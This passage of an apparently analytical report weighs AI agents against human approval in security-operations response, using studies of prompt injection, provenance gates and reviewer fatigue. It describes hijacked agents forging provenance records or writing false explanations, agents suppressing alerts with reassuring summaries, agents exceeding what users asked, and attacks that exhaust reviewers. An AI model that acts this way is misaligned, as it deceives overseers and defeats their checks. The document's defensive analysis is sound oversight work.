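The test demonstrates well that the attack can reach a real firewall, but eight scenarios are too few to measure the defence. Zero in eight is compatible with a true rate as high as 37 per cent. If the defence did nothing, a difference at least as large as three to zero in either direction would still arise by chance about one time in five. Nguyen acknowledges that the test used one model and one deployment.

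The rule has to be in code outside the model, since a model can ignore provenance labels in its prompt. The gate in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) blocks actions by default, including when the provenance is unknown, an approval has expired or the type of action is unrecognised.

The record of origin also needs protection. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a gate that hides dangerous tools from an agent until a record shows they are authorised. No injections succeeded while that record was intact, but 25 per cent did in tests where the injected text could forge it.

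### Genuine records with false contents

A source address can be false even if the parser extracts it correctly. Some network traffic, such as a single UDP packet, needs no reply, so the sender can put any source address in it. Web servers behind a proxy often take the visitor's address from a header that the visitor can write. An attacker could therefore send a fake scan that seems to come from the network gateway. Nguyen's rule would allow a request to block the gateway, because the gateway's address is in the source field.

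A firewall that refuses to block the organisation's own addresses would catch this case, but the attacker could fake a customer's address instead. The SOC can require evidence of a completed connection before it blocks an outside address.

Errors in asset labels are harder to notice. Agent-Lock copies the register every hour and caches each label for up to 60 minutes, so a label could be almost two hours old. A new domain controller that isn't in the register is still protected, because unknown machines count as Tier-0. But an ordinary server promoted to domain controller keeps its old label and doesn't get that protection. The SOC could reduce this risk by checking which machines answer login requests and treating them as Tier-0 too.

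Under the cautious default, if the register leaves out a tenth of the laptops, the agent can't isolate any of those when they are infected. This makes an unregistered laptop a good place for an intruder to hide from the agent.

If the agent dismisses an alert, a gate can't recover it, because there is no action for the gate to check. The SOC can treat closing an alert as an action and require trusted evidence for it, such as a matching maintenance ticket. But the agent can avoid that requirement by leaving the alert open and writing a reassuring summary or moving it to the bottom of the queue. The remaining protection is to have analysts recheck a random sample of alerts. If an intrusion raised five alerts and the agent suppressed them all, a 2 per cent sample would include at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent sample about 41 per cent of the time.

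### How much time an approval can take

Addington accepts that human review works but argues that it gives up the speed that justifies using an agent. If a person has to review every decision, the agent only makes recommendations. The lost speed matters more when attackers move faster.

CrowdStrike puts the average "breakout time" of criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, measured from the attacker's first access to their move to another machine. The fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one intrusion, attackers began taking data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells fast detection, and its average doesn't show how many intrusions were much faster or slower.

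If an alert arrives after five minutes and an analyst answers within ten, the analyst is still faster than the average attacker. Nobody can approve an action in time to stop the 27-second attack, and a language model probably couldn't stop it either, since ten steps at five seconds each take 50 seconds. The fastest attacks are therefore a better argument for fixed rules that act immediately than for unsupervised agents. Agents have the clearest advantage over people against attacks that take a few minutes, and at night, when an approval may wait for hours.

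### What reviewers catch

Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer would stop a bad action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let about 40 per cent of these through, and an automated reviewer let through about 46 per cent.

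Another group could set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. They mostly chose to have the agent ask each time, then approved its requests. About 60 per cent of the excessive actions went through, nearly all with a person's approval.

Trained analysts should recognise a bad security action more often than Yan's participants, who were members of the public with no professional software background. But those participants had only 18 actions to consider, and more than a third were excessive. Analysts would see far more requests and far fewer bad ones, which makes it harder to stay attentive. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

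*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, using a model of reviewer fatigue, that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. In its example, a reviewer with five requests reads each one, but a reviewer on the three-hundredth request approves a malicious action out of habit. The paper calculates this effect rather than observing it in people, but the effect is plausible. Attackers could exploit it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

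The wording of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, an analyst asked to isolate 10.0.4.17 needs to know that it is a payroll workstation, who is using it and which evidence points to it. The gate should take those facts from the register and the original logs, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing false explanation.

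Some requests look harmless even when they are described well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, someone asked to approve closing the log collector's second route also needs to know that the agent has already closed the first.

A SOC can test its reviewers by occasionally sending them a request they should reject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, rotating them between tasks, and making sure they don't benefit from approving its work.

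### Five people against automated defenders

Nyberg and colleagues ran the most realistic comparison here of human and automated defenders. An automated attacker had two hours in a practice network while simulated employees sent email and opened files. The defender could turn off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The researchers ran 134 episodes with automated defenders, including some in which the defender did nothing. Five people experienced in log analysis then did the same job.

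None of the automated defenders was a language model. One followed a fixed rule that responded to every recognised sign of attack, and two had learned from a simulator, one of them with false alarms included in its training. The score added the harm done by the attacker to the cost of machines that the defender made unavailable, so lower is better. These are the averages with simulated employees present:

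| Defender | Focused attacker: harm + disruption | Total | Exploring attacker: harm + disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 + 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 + 0 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 + 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 + 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Trained without false alarms | 1,435 + 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 + 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Trained with false alarms | 1,655 + 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 + 5,565 | 8,597 |
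| People | 2,141 + 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 + 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against the exploring attacker, people limited the harm as well as the most aggressive automated defender did, with less than a tenth of the disruption. They did this by ignoring false alarms. Against the focused attacker, which compromised few valuable machines, doing nothing scored best on average, narrowly ahead of the people.

That result depends on how heavily the study weighs harm. Against the focused attacker, harm would have to count about 10 per cent more for the people to do better than doing nothing, and more than three times as much for the best automated defender to do so. An organisation with very sensitive data might well weigh harm that heavily.

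The comparison favours people in some ways. Each person watched one network, with no queue of other alerts, and the attack took about two hours to reach its goal. Only three people faced the focused attacker, and only two faced the exploring one. A language model can read the logs themselves, so it might recognise more false alarms than these defenders, but the agents in Barnes's test could read the logs too and also acted against the wrong targets.

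### Dry runs and undoing a response

A SOC can act quickly with less risk if it tests each action first and can reverse it. In *AgentSOC*, Roy and Singh (2026) propose that each response start as a dry run, which records what the action would do without doing it. Plans that would greatly affect the business go to an analyst, and the rest run automatically, with a way to undo them. Their small prototype tested the reasoning that leads to a proposed action, so it doesn't show how much harm the dry runs would prevent.

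AgentSOC ranks actions by a score. In the prototype, this was 0.7 times the expected containment minus 0.3 times the business impact, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Isolating a finance workstation scored 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.60. Disabling the user's account scored about 0.50. With these weights, even an action with the maximum business impact would score above zero, the score for doing nothing, if its expected containment were above 0.43. The rule that sends high-impact plans to an analyst is therefore essential. An organisation can change the weights, but somebody still has to estimate both values correctly for each action.

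A dry run can confirm that the target exists and the command is valid, and it can list the known systems that depend on the machine, but it will miss any dependency that nobody has recorded. Isolating one machine before the rest of a group gives better evidence, though isolating that machine may turn out to be a mistake.

Undoing an action also has limits. Blocking an address or isolating a laptop is easy to reverse, but a deleted file may be unrecoverable, and killing a process can destroy unsaved work and the evidence in its memory. Even a reversible action may alert the intruder that the SOC has noticed them. The gate should supply the undo command rather than take it from the plan on the agent's form, because a hijacked agent could put a harmful command there.

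The SOC must also check that the action worked. In Nyberg and colleagues' network, some responses never ran because a queue was full. For a time, the simulated employees also turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down. A gate that records an isolation as soon as it sends the command could lead an analyst to believe that an infected machine is cut off when it is still connected.

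### Which actions should wait for a person

The case for involving a person in every consequential decision rests on good evidence that agents act too readily and that capable people can contain an attack with much less disruption. A person can also notice when a permitted action makes no sense, and can answer for the decision afterwards. The agencies' joint guidance recommends human involvement for high-impact actions. However, the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that a person who approves everything adds little besides delay. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial products for often leaving users to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they barely control.

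The two sides are closer than they sound. Agent-Lock, which Addington designed to preserve speed, still escalates ambiguous and high-impact actions. What remains in dispute is the large group of moderately disruptive ones, such as isolating an ordinary laptop, and a simple calculation helps with those. Let *p* be the chance that the action is right, *L* the extra harm if a right action has to wait, *W* the harm of a wrong action and *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would stop. Acting at once is better when

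*pL* > (1 − *p*)*cW*.

The left side is the loss from waiting, and the right side is the harm the reviewer would prevent. Suppose 70 per cent of the agent's actions are correct, as in Barnes's test, and the reviewer stops 60 per cent of the wrong ones, as Yan's participants did. Acting at once is better if *L* is more than about a quarter of *W*. Those rates come from very different settings, so a SOC should measure its own.

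For an ordinary laptop, *W* may be an hour of one employee's work, while a delay could let the intruder reach other machines. The gate should let the agent isolate the laptop immediately, up to a small limit, and have an analyst review the decision later. For a domain controller, *W* includes the harm to everyone who can't log in, so a person should decide even during a fast attack. A later review can't restore a wiped disk, so *W* is very large for wiping, and there is little reason to hurry once the machine is isolated.

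The gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. If a request to isolate a group of laptops gets no reply within five minutes, the gate could isolate one laptop and page a second analyst. A request involving a Tier-0 asset should wait until an analyst replies. Attackers may try to exhaust the analysts with false incidents before the real one, so the gate should combine requests about the same incident and limit how many each analyst receives. When analysts reach that limit, more analysts have to join. Raising the limit would tire the existing ones and make their approval a weak check.
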